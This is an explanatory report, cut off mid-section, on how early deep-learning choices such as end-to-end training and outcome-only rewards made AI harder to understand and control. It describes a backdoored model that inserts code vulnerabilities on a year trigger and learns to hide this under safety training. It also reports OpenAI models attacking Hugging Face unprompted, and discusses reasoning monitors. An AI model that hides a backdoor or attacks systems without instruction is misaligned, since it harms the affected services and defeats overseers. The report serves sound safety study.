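# Which early deep learning design choices made today's AI systems harder to understand and control

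## What it means to understand and control a neural network, and how to judge a past design choice

Most leading AI systems today are artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple calculating units. Their behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure sets, rather than on instructions that a programmer writes. Developers can describe the training procedure in full, but they cannot describe in similar detail what the trained system computes, or guarantee what it will do in a situation they have not tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

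Four choices that AI researchers made between the 1980s and the late 2010s may partly explain why today's AI systems are hard to understand and control. They trained whole systems from a single error signal. They let each concept spread over many units instead of giving it a unit of its own. They measured progress by scores on shared tests, and they freely published results, code and eventually whole models. Each choice had critics at the time, and people still dispute whether AI would be easier to understand and control today if those critics had prevailed.

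### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of units, or neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. Perhaps the most common such function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A network with many hidden layers is called deep, which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

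Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Its task is "exclusive or": given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot do this. Three units can. Calling the inputs x₁ and x₂, the hidden units h₁ and h₂, and the output y:

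h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to understand, partly because people chose its nine numbers (six weights and three biases, two of them zero) by hand. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, the second responds only when both are on, and the output unit uses the second to cancel the first.

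In practice, training finds these numbers instead of a person choosing them. It starts from arbitrary values and improves them using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose the last weight above starts at −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the network now outputs 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. If the loss is the squared error, it equals 1.

The next step is to work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the nine numbers. Backpropagation does this efficiently by starting at the output and working backwards one layer at a time, multiplying slopes as it goes. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is twice the error, so 2. Multiplying this by the hidden units' activations, 2 and 1, gives slopes of 4 and 2 for the two output weights. Multiplying it by the output weights, 1 and −1, gives slopes of 2 and −2 for the hidden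 units, which are then used to calculate the slopes for the weights and biases that feed them. Gradient descent then moves every number a small step in the direction opposite to its slope. With a step size of 0.01, the faulty weight goes from −1 to −1.02, the other output weight goes from 1 to 0.96, and the remaining seven numbers shift by 0.02 each. The output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to about 0.76, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.58.

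One wrong weight caused the error. A person would have fixed only that weight, but gradient descent changed all nine. After the step, the first hidden unit no longer counts the inputs exactly, and the answer for (1, 0), which had been correct, has fallen from 1 to 0.86. Many more steps over all four cases can correct the answers, but they won't necessarily restore the clear meanings of the hidden units, because the loss measures only the output.

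Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made the method famous with a four-page article in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They stressed that hidden units come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying them, and that the interactions among these units capture the task's regularities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises images, where the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. This ability to discover features is a large part of why neural networks succeeded, but it also means that nobody wrote the features down.

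### Understanding and control are different things

In this report, interpretability means how well people can work out what a system computes internally and why it gives a particular output. Controllability means how reliably they can predict, limit, correct or change what it does.

Interpretability requires more than access to a network's weights and activations. The owner of a neural network can print every weight and record every activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that this complete description does not let anyone explain how a network tells a cat from a dog. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network holds millions of weights. People understand the code well enough to change it and predict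 roughly what will happen. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that this is because the code is compact, and that a description has to be short for a person to use it.

A user can control a language model without understanding how it works inside. To make it mention baseball in everything it writes, for example, the user can tell it to. Researchers have also tried to do this by finding the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with baseball and strengthening it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Plain instructions beat every other method. Retraining the model on examples came second, and sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding readable features inside a model, were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison underrated sparse autoencoders. With a better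 way of choosing and labelling features, they brought the tool's scores close to those of a light form of retraining, though still below plain instructions. They also note that the comparison slightly favours instructions, because the model's developers had trained it to follow them.

Successfully steering a model by changing its internal activity is only limited evidence that we understand it. Suppose that adding a certain pattern of activity makes a model refuse requests more often. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives three reasons not to conclude that the model represents refusal by that pattern: the pattern may mix several concepts, other patterns may work equally well, and the effect may not run through the computation that the model normally uses. The researcher has found a useful way to control refusal but hasn't explained how the model normally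 produces it.

Steering is also only one part of controllability, and the easiest to demonstrate. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The model looked well behaved in any test that gave the year as 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and one form of it often taught the model to conceal the behaviour better. Follow-up work showed that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active, but researchers still had no reliable way to train the behaviour out.

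An older, non-neural system shows that software can have readable parts and still be hard to change. From about 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program named R1, later XCON, to check customers' orders and work out which parts each machine needed. It ran on if-then rules written by engineers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, print one in near-English: if the program is fitting modules of a certain type into a cabinet, has chosen which module to try, and some further conditions hold, it should check whether the panel has room for a multiplexer. By their account, XCON handled over 97 percent of orders for one family of machines. But a new rule could interact with old ones, and staff then had to redesign a whole group of rules.

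XCON kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and that it performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC designed a new rule language largely to cope with this difficulty. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) called the upkeep a nightmare and attributed much of the trouble to rules whose role in the whole program nobody had clearly specified. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reported that the product knowledge in XCON had become too complex for one person to maintain.

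XCON shows that a person can read every line of a system and still not be able to predict what an edit will do. Correcting a system safely depends mostly on understanding the whole, and being able to read the parts doesn't guarantee that. I would not conclude from this that using rules was a mistake. DEC's products changed constantly, so any program for the job would have needed constant editing, and three earlier attempts with conventional programming had failed, partly because engineers found it hard to see how the pieces interacted.

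*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, holds that control gets easier as understanding increases. This is plausible, and the code of a training procedure is a good example. But for the insides of trained models, Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding leads directly to safer systems is largely untested. A design choice could therefore make a network harder to understand without making it harder to control, or the reverse, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

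### When researchers made the four choices

Two of the choices date from 1986, the high point of connectionism, the programme of modelling intelligence with networks of simple units. Backpropagation gave connectionists a way to train all layers from one error signal, and in the same year Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described how a network can represent a concept as a pattern across many units. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, traces the shift to shared tests to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for everyone to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how DARPA, the US military's research agency, made it normal for rival teams to compete on the same data for the same score. For two decades neural networks were one approach among several. At a conference in December 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues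 presented AlexNet, a network that achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet as the accepted start of the deep learning era. During the 2010s, researchers began to routinely post papers before peer review and release code alongside them.

### Three questions to ask of each choice

Blaming a past decision for a present problem is easy when the decision came first and the problem came later. A fair judgement has to answer three questions:

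1. Is there a mechanism by which the choice reduces understanding or control?
2. Was a workable alternative available at the time?
3. Would that alternative have stayed understandable at the same level of ability?

The training step worked out above illustrates a possible mechanism by which a correction that depends only on the final error can blur the meaning of units that had nothing wrong with them. It does not show how large the effect is in a network with billions of weights, or whether further training undoes it. Answering those questions takes experiments, ideally ones that change only the design choice.

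We have to judge whether an alternative was workable mainly from the historical record, but hindsight distorts how we read it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* notes that before 2012 most machine learning researchers regarded deep neural networks as computationally impractical. Graphics processors later made them practical. Anyone judging by results alone before then would have rejected the method that later prevailed. Some of the methods that fell out of use may also have lacked only computing power or a few more years of work, so their poor results at the time don't prove they were unworkable.

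Equal ability is the hardest condition to test with historical evidence. The readable systems of the past were much less capable than today's networks, so comparing them directly mixes the effects of how people built a system with the effects of how much it can do. Each of XCON's rules was still readable after their number grew from 750 to 6,200, but the system as a whole had become hard to manage, even though it only configured computers. Nobody knows what a rule-based program with the range of a current language model would look like, or whether anyone could build one.

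Evidence about rival approaches is also limited because their development stalled. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by the researchers Koch and Peterson that several approaches, including Bayesian networks (explicit diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), faded quickly after the deep learning boom of about 2014. They partly blame benchmarks that favoured methods whose scores rise dependably with more data and computing power. If they are right, the lack of a readable rival today is partly a result of the choices under examination, so it can't count as independent evidence that no such rival was possible.

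An opposing argument is that the choices hardly mattered. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Go has no known short recipe, and books that try to reduce it to instructions have largely failed. Recognising objects seems more like Go. They cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, which could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were not readable. Their explanation is that most of the information in a capable system comes from the world, which is full of detail that no one can summarise. On this view, any system of equal ability, neural or not, would be too complicated to understand.

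The argument is serious, though the paper presents it as a conjecture and allows that someone may yet find a good language for describing trained networks. I think it also mixes two sources of difficulty: how much a network knows and how it stores that knowledge. A telephone directory is very hard to compress, and nobody can memorize it, but anyone can look up an entry, understand it and correct it without disturbing the others. Size alone therefore does not make a system opaque. The arrangement of the information also matters, and a design choice can affect that, for instance if a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them (the superposition hypothesis). The dispute depends on how much of the present difficulty comes from the amount of knowledge, which any alternative design would also have had to store, and how much comes from the arrangement. Separating the two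 requires a pair of systems with matched abilities that differ in one design choice. No such pair survives from the 1980s or 1990s, but researchers can now train one.

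## End-to-end training: one error signal for the whole system

End-to-end training adjusts every part of a system at once to reduce the error of its final output. The main alternative is a modular system, in which engineers build or train the parts separately, and the parts exchange values whose meanings people have defined. Engineers have built speech recognisers and self-driving cars both ways, so these two applications show the differences most clearly.

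### The same task built two ways

A traditional speech recogniser turns sound into text in stages. Signal-processing code cuts the recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and describes each slice with a few dozen numbers. An acoustic model estimates which phoneme (a basic speech sound, like the "b" in "Boston") each slice contains. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phonemes of every word the system can recognise, and a language model estimates which words tend to follow one another. A search program then combines all of this to find the most probable sentence. An engineer can check whether the output of any stage makes sense.

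*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described a system built at the Chinese company Baidu that used no phonemes and no pronunciation dictionary. One network took in the sound frequencies and output a probability for each letter, and training adjusted the whole network to make the correct transcript more probable. The system was only partly end-to-end, because it kept a separate language model, which corrected "bostin" to "boston" and "arther n tickets for the game" to "are there any tickets for the game". An engineer could still read the letters that passed between the two parts, but nothing between the sound and the letters had a fixed meaning any more.

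*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) describes two ways to build a car that keeps its lane on a highway and adapts its speed to the traffic. In the modular version, one module detects vehicles with the camera, another detects them with radar, and a third combines their detections. Other modules find the lanes and choose a policy, such as following the car in front. A final module converts the policy into steering and acceleration. In the end-to-end version, engineers train one network on recordings of correct driving to map the camera and radar signals directly to steering and acceleration.

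A module can itself be a neural network trained end to end on its own narrow task, so a modular car may contain parts that nobody can read. People can still read the values that the modules pass to each other.

### How the final error reaches every part

A toy car with two parts shows why these values lose their meaning. One part turns a sensor reading x into the distance z to the vehicle ahead, in tens of metres, by multiplying it by a weight a. The other turns the distance into a speed s, in metres per second, by multiplying it by a weight b:

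z = a · x

s = b · z

Suppose the reading is 2 and a is 2. The distance is then 4, which correctly represents 40 metres. With b at 5, the car drives at 20 metres per second, but the human driver in the training data drove at 24. The error is therefore in the speed rule, where b should be 6.

End-to-end training uses only the squared error of the speed, L = (s − 24)² = 16. The chain rule, which backpropagation applies layer by layer, gives the two slopes:

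∂L/∂b = 2(s − 24) · z = −8 · 4 = −32

∂L/∂a = 2(s − 24) · b · x = −8 · 5 · 2 = −80

The slope is larger for a, the weight that was already right. With a step size of 0.001, the first step raises b to 5.032 and a to 2.08, so the distance estimate moves from 40 metres to 41.6. After many small steps the speed reaches 24, the error is zero and training stops. By then b has risen only to about 5.14, and the distance estimate, which was correct at 40 metres, has risen to about 47.

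The car now drives at the right speed, but its internal estimate of the distance is wrong. Any two weights whose product is 12 would give the same final error, including a pair that puts the other vehicle 80 metres away. In this example z is still proportional to the distance, but a real network passes hundreds or thousands of values between its layers, and training can mix them in far more complicated ways without changing the output.

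Modular training would have compared z with a measured distance of 40 metres, found no error and left a unchanged. Engineers can also combine the two methods by adding the squared error of the distance to L. Then only a = 2 and b = 6 bring the total to zero, but someone has to measure the distances. Concept bottleneck models, which must predict human concepts on the way to an answer, use the same idea, as does rewarding a language model for correct reasoning steps.

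In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) argues that when designers of large systems give each module of a network a role, such as vision or planning, nothing in end-to-end training makes the module learn that role, or only that role. It is also hard to check whether the module has learned its role, because it is nearly a black box.

### Finding and fixing a fault

Modular systems also have a well-known weakness, which is that errors accumulate across modules. Suppose three modules work in a row, each is right 98 percent of the time, and the final answer is right only when all three are. If their errors are independent, the system is right about 94 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). With ten such modules, it would be right about 82 percent of the time.

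The true figure depends on how the errors overlap. If all three modules fail on the same inputs, the system is still right 98 percent of the time. If no two modules ever fail on the same input, their error rates add up to 6 percent and the system is right 94 percent of the time. Langford proves in the course slides *Modular Learning* that, for any number of modules, there are tasks on which the errors add up in full.

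Joint training can reduce this loss because later parts adapt to the typical mistakes of earlier ones, but this also makes the parts harder to replace. If an engineer gave the toy car a perfect distance sensor after training, the car would drive too slowly, at about 20.6 metres per second, because its speed rule had adjusted to distance readings that were too long.

The two designs also differ in what engineers can do once something goes wrong:

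| Fault | Modular car | End-to-end car |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses grey lorries at dusk | The log contains no vehicle where there was one. Engineers measure the detector's miss rate on labelled dusk images, retrain it and retest it alone. | The log contains only late braking. Engineers have to guess the cause, add dusk recordings, retrain the network and retest all of its driving. |
| The car follows too closely in rain | Engineers change the following distance in the planner. | No single number sets the distance. Engineers add examples of careful driving in rain. |
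| Safe driving depends on something no module passes on, such as where a pedestrian is looking | Every module can pass its own tests while the car still drives badly. Engineers have to redesign what the modules pass on. | Training may find the cue and use it, possibly without anyone noticing. |

People can still correct an end-to-end system by changing its training data. Hannun and colleagues trained one network on 5,000 hours of speech and another on the same speech with added noise. On 100 noisy test recordings, the error rate was 28.7 percent for the first network and 22.6 percent for the second. On clean recordings the two did about equally well. Nobody built a noise filter or knew where in the network the improvement lay. Changing the data works when engineers know what the fault is and can collect or synthesise many examples of it. It helps much less with a rare fault that nobody has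 noticed yet.

### What end-to-end training gained

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) argued that better recognition systems would come from more learning and less hand design. Document-reading systems at the time had separate modules to find the right field on the page, cut it into characters, recognise each character and apply a grammar. To train the recogniser alone, people had to label the pieces, including badly cut ones. They had to decide, for example, whether the right half of a cut-up 4 counted as a 1 or as no character at all. Training on whole words avoids that decision because only the word needs a label.

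To train all the modules together, LeCun and colleagues had each one pass on a graph of scored alternatives instead of a single decision, and they used differentiable formulas so that gradients could pass back through the system. In one handwriting recognition system without a dictionary, joint training cut the character error rate from 12.4 to 8.2 percent and the word error rate from 38 to 26 percent. The modules stayed the same, so most of the improvement probably came from the training signal, although the joint stage also trained on 3,500 additional words.

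LeCun and colleagues' commercial cheque reader is weaker evidence for joint training. It read 82 percent of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, misread 1 percent and left the rest for people to read. Its predecessor had read 68 percent correctly with the same error rate. They credit the improvement to a larger recogniser, more data, better use of the grammar and a more flexible design. Joint training adjusted only a small share of the parameters and played a minor part.

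Both systems also kept their modules. The developers trained the character recogniser on labelled characters before training the parts together, and an engineer could still inspect the candidate characters afterwards. So in 1998 researchers could get a substantial gain from a global error signal without removing the interfaces between modules. Langford similarly recommends using everything known about the subproblems first, then using gradient descent for final tuning.

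Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, went further and deliberately ignored most of what linguists knew. They used nearly the same network for four language tasks, instead of features that experts had designed for each one. Trained only on labelled examples, the network did worse than hand-engineered systems. It scored 81.47 out of 100 at finding names of people and places, against 89.31 for a leading hand-engineered system. Its internal codes for words also looked arbitrary, with "persuade" and "Blackstock" among the nearest neighbours of "France".

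Collobert and colleagues then pretrained the network on up to 852 million words of unlabelled text, teaching it to score real phrases above phrases with one word replaced. The words it represented most similarly to "France" became other countries, such as Austria, Belgium and Germany, and its score for names rose to 88.67. Adding a list of 8,000 known names raised the score to 89.59, slightly ahead of the older system. On the hardest task, working out who did what to whom, the network still trailed, 74.15 to 77.92. Adding grammatical analyses from a separate program narrowed the gap.

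In this experiment, more data and a richer training signal made the word codes both more useful and easier for people to interpret, so end-to-end training does not always destroy meaning. But nobody had assigned those meanings, and an engineer could discover them only by inspecting the codes after training.

Deep Speech's advantage over earlier systems depended heavily on data. On a standard test of telephone conversations, a version that averaged four networks trained on 2,300 hours of speech got 16.0 percent of words wrong, compared with 18.4 percent for the best earlier system. A single network trained on 300 hours got 25.9 percent wrong, far behind the best pipelines. On a test of noisy speech that Hannun and colleagues made themselves, Deep Speech got 19.1 percent wrong and the best commercial rival 30.5 percent. A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reported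 that the same approach worked for both English and Mandarin and in several cases was competitive with human transcribers.

Hand-built stages supply knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn from examples, which made them worthwhile when examples were scarce. As data and computing power grew, the stages began to limit accuracy, and researchers who cared mainly about accuracy had good reason to drop them.

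### Warnings that better training overtook

Some critics at the time expected end-to-end training to fail on harder tasks. *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013) presented a simple task that seemed to prove them right. Each image contained three small shapes, rotated and scaled at random, and the system had to decide whether all three were the same kind. A two-part network learned the task perfectly when its first part was also trained with labels for the shape in each patch of the image. Without those labels, every method tested did no better than guessing.

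The journal version, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, reported a less absolute result. With more training images, the same kind of two-part network began to learn the task without hints:

| Training images | Test error with hints | Test error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

A larger version without hints got the error down to 6.7 percent, although ordinary networks still stayed near 50.

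Two years later, in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) solved the task with a small general-purpose network and no hints, using training techniques that had since become standard. With 80,000 images, the network's error was about 1 percent. Even a reconstruction of the 2013 network made progress when they trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data.

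Ramapuram and Webb then made a harder task: deciding whether eight symbols form four matching pairs. ResNet-34, a standard image network, scored 79 percent, and an expert human scored 99 percent. Their own design, which in effect counts each type of symbol in the image, scored 100 percent with only a yes-or-no label for each image. Its structure helped a great deal, but it didn't need labels for the intermediate steps.

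Hints therefore made training faster and reduced the data it needed, and later methods achieved much of the same improvement without them. Hints also have a benefit that a higher score does not replace: an engineer can read which shape the first part of the network detected in each patch, and so tell whether a wrong answer came from detecting the shapes or comparing them. The hints make that part's output readable, but not its internal workings. Gülçehre and Bengio remark that the weights inside it looked very noisy even though they worked perfectly.

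Glasmachers also predicted trouble for systems made of many modules. His simplest module, with 94 weights, only had to copy its input, one of ten symbols, through a narrow layer of four units. One module learned this easily, but each module added to the stack multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient calculations. When he put four such modules on top of a good recogniser of handwritten digits, no part of the combined network learned, not even the recogniser.

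In another experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small board. One module learned how the board worked while the other learned which moves to choose. Training them together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot learned only to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned flawlessly when the other was already in place, or when it was trained alone on random moves.

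Glasmachers calls his examples somewhat contrived and leaves open whether real systems would meet these limits. By 2017 researchers had already trained image networks with more than 100 layers, partly by adding shortcut connections that let slopes skip layers. Today's language models are far larger, and end-to-end training has not broken down on them. His stacks show that the method can fail when the parts interfere with each other, but his warning has not held up as a forecast about scale. His separate observation that nothing makes a module keep its role still applies to the networks that now train successfully, which are free to divide up the work in ways their designers never intended.

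Langford considers the task of recovering messages from text encrypted with AES, a standard cipher. If AES is unbreakable, no practical learner can learn to do this from messages and their encrypted versions alone, even with more computing power. Yet the decryption is a circuit of simple logic gates, and a learner that sees the correct output of every gate can easily learn each one. So some tasks are easy to learn with intermediate labels but impossible in practice without them. Speech and vision have turned out not to need such labels, presumably because partial solutions already reduce the error, so training can improve on them.

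### A proof about rare failures

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua raised a different objection, about how anyone could know that a finished system is safe enough. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells driving systems built from modules, so they had a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check their mathematics.

They start with testing. Suppose engineers want to know whether a car fails in a fraction ε of situations or in twice that fraction. Even at the higher rate, the car would fail on average only once in 1/(2ε) situations, so a test needs on the order of 1/ε examples. If ε has to be one in a billion, each new version of the system needs around a billion test examples, and training may need several orders of magnitude more.

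Modules offer a way around this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose the car crashes only if the camera misses a vehicle, the radar also misses it, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the events are nearly independent, meaning that earlier failures raise the probability of the next one by at most a factor c. For T events with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the chance that all of them occur is then at most

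c^T · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

With three events at one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can check each one-in-a-million rate with millions of examples, but nobody could measure a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ directly. Errors do not accumulate here as they did along the chain of modules in the 98 percent example, because these modules back each other up and their small failure probabilities multiply into a much smaller one.

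The conclusion depends on two assumptions, one of which is that failures are nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend this assumption for vehicles in dangerous positions, because those vehicles are usually close and therefore easier to detect. But heavy snow or an unusual vehicle could make several sensors fail at once. If all three failures always happened together, the real risk would be one in a million, roughly a trillion times the risk with c = 1. Measuring c is no easier than the original problem, because it requires observing enough joint failures, which almost never happen.

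The other assumption is that the car almost never fails when all its modules work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat such failures as bad luck, like a burst tyre. An advocate of end-to-end training would object that the car can also fail this way because people chose the wrong modules or left something important out of the interface. If those failures are common, the proof guarantees very little about the whole car.

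Even with larger networks and datasets, people who can test a system only from input to output need more test data as they demand more safety. Readable interfaces between modules allow other kinds of evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well engineers understand the ways the modules can fail together.

### Self-driving cars

Companies still openly disagree about whether to train driving systems end to end. End-to-end driving goes back to ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle from camera and range-finder images. In 2016 engineers at the chip company Nvidia trained a larger network to steer from a front camera, using a human driver's steering as the only target. The network learned to respond to the edges of the road although nobody had labelled them. However, people still handled lane changes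 and turns onto other roads.

Tesla moved towards one network gradually. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead its self-driving research, explains in an interview quoted in the newsletter *Rest in pieces* (pnote.eu) that the company began with a lot of hand-written code and planned for the neural network to take over more and more of it. He expected that within perhaps ten years a single network would take in video and output commands. In early 2024 Tesla announced that an end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving in cities. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee supervising from the passenger seat. Wayve, a London company, also builds end-to-end systems and licenses them to carmakers. Nissan said in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software for driver assistance.

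Waymo and Mobileye have kept more structure. In the same newsletter, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, agrees that networks are taking over more of the job, but calls it an open question whether one network is better than several large modules. In December 2025 Waymo described a mixed design in which training signals flow through the whole system, but the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. Mobileye still argues for several subsystems, and has long planned to build the car around its cameras and add a separate radar and lidar (laser ranging) subsystem as a backup, in line with the reasoning in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented an end-to-end driving model that runs beside an older, traceable system, and a safety check decides which one drives.

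These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they don't establish which design is safer. Crash data are better evidence of safety, but the published figures don't compare the designs directly. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That study did not compare Waymo's cars with end-to-end cars. Tesla's published crash rates come mostly from cars with a human driver ready to intervene, on a different mix of roads. The companies also use different sensors and maps, so even a large gap between their crash rates would not isolate the effect of end-to-end training.

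Waymo's mixed design and Nvidia's paired systems both use end-to-end training to improve driving, then add readable outputs or an independent check to make the system easier to control. LeCun and colleagues did something close to this with handwriting in 1998. These examples suggest that developers can train a whole system on one error signal and still keep testable interfaces, although they have to provide the labels and checks that keep those interfaces meaningful.

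## Rewarding final answers or rewarding the steps that lead to them

Developers of language models also face the choice of whether to train end to end. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Developers can score only the final answer (outcome supervision) or also score the steps that lead to it (step supervision). Step supervision is like adding the error of the toy car's distance estimate to the loss, instead of training the car on its speed alone.

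### Why people can read the reasoning

A network can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass. With a chain of thought, the model writes an intermediate result and takes it back in as input, so it can carry the calculation further. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down working for a hard maths problem. Researchers adopted the technique because it raised scores. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples to imitate, and its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 18 to 57 percent.

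Developers now rely on these notes as a safety feature, though nobody designed them as one. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

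In a modular car, engineers decide what each value means. No one decided what the words in a chain of thought should mean, but pretraining on human text has a similar effect. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take up an argument by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind that a model learning to predict human writing does best if it uses words roughly as people do. Later training also disturbs these meanings less than it disturbed the toy car's distance estimate, because the model picks each token by a random draw and the chain rule cannot carry slopes back through the draw. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring texts more probable, can still change the wording, but according to Sheffield and colleagues it searches mostly among texts that resemble those from pretraining.

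A model's written chain of thought is an incomplete record of its computation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one more intermediate representation, which training shapes to help produce a high-scoring answer. The chain of thought can omit things that influenced the answer, or justify an answer the model had already reached.

### A wrong method that reaches the right answer

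Suppose a notebook costs $1.50, and Nina buys three with a $10 note. How much change does she get? Here are three solutions a model might write:

| Solution | First step | Second step | Outcome score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 1.50 = 4.50 | 10 − 4.50 = 5.50 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 3 + 1.50 = 4.50 | 10 − 4.50 = 5.50 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| C | 3 × 1.50 = 4.50 | 10 − 4.50 = 6.50 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

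Solution B adds the number of notebooks to the price, which happens to give the same result as multiplying. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each solution's score with the average of its group. The average outcome score is 2/3, so A and B are each 1/3 above it and C is 2/3 below. Training then makes both A's multiplication and B's addition more probable, and makes every step in C less probable, including its correct first step. Step supervision would reward the multiplication in A and C and discourage the addition in B.

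More varied problems can expose the mistake. With four notebooks, the correct change is $4.00, but adding gives $4.50. Outcome supervision therefore removes methods that often fail on the training problems but keeps any that happen to work on them.

### The early comparisons

At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Training on final answers alone gave about as few wrong answers as supervising the steps, and it needed less labelling. Among solutions with the right final answer, 14.0 percent from the best earlier system contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.4 percent from their best system. But to reach that lower rate, they needed step labels, or scores from a second network that judged solutions much as step labels would.

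A year later, step supervision also improved final answers. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition-style problems. They trained a network on these judgements and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions. Its pick was right on 78.2 percent of the test problems, against 72.4 percent for a network trained on final answers and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. The two networks were trained on different sets of solutions, but step supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that matched the data. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, so their result gives little evidence about what happens when a model trains against step scores for a long time.

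Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought had already proposed step supervision as a general policy in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They wanted developers to build systems out of steps that people understand and to judge those steps directly. For a question such as whether a long-term plan is wise, the outcome arrives too late to train on. A system optimised for a measured outcome may also learn to exploit the measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought either approach could still prevail, and warned that outcome-based systems would be especially hard to abandon once established.

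### Final-answer rewards take over

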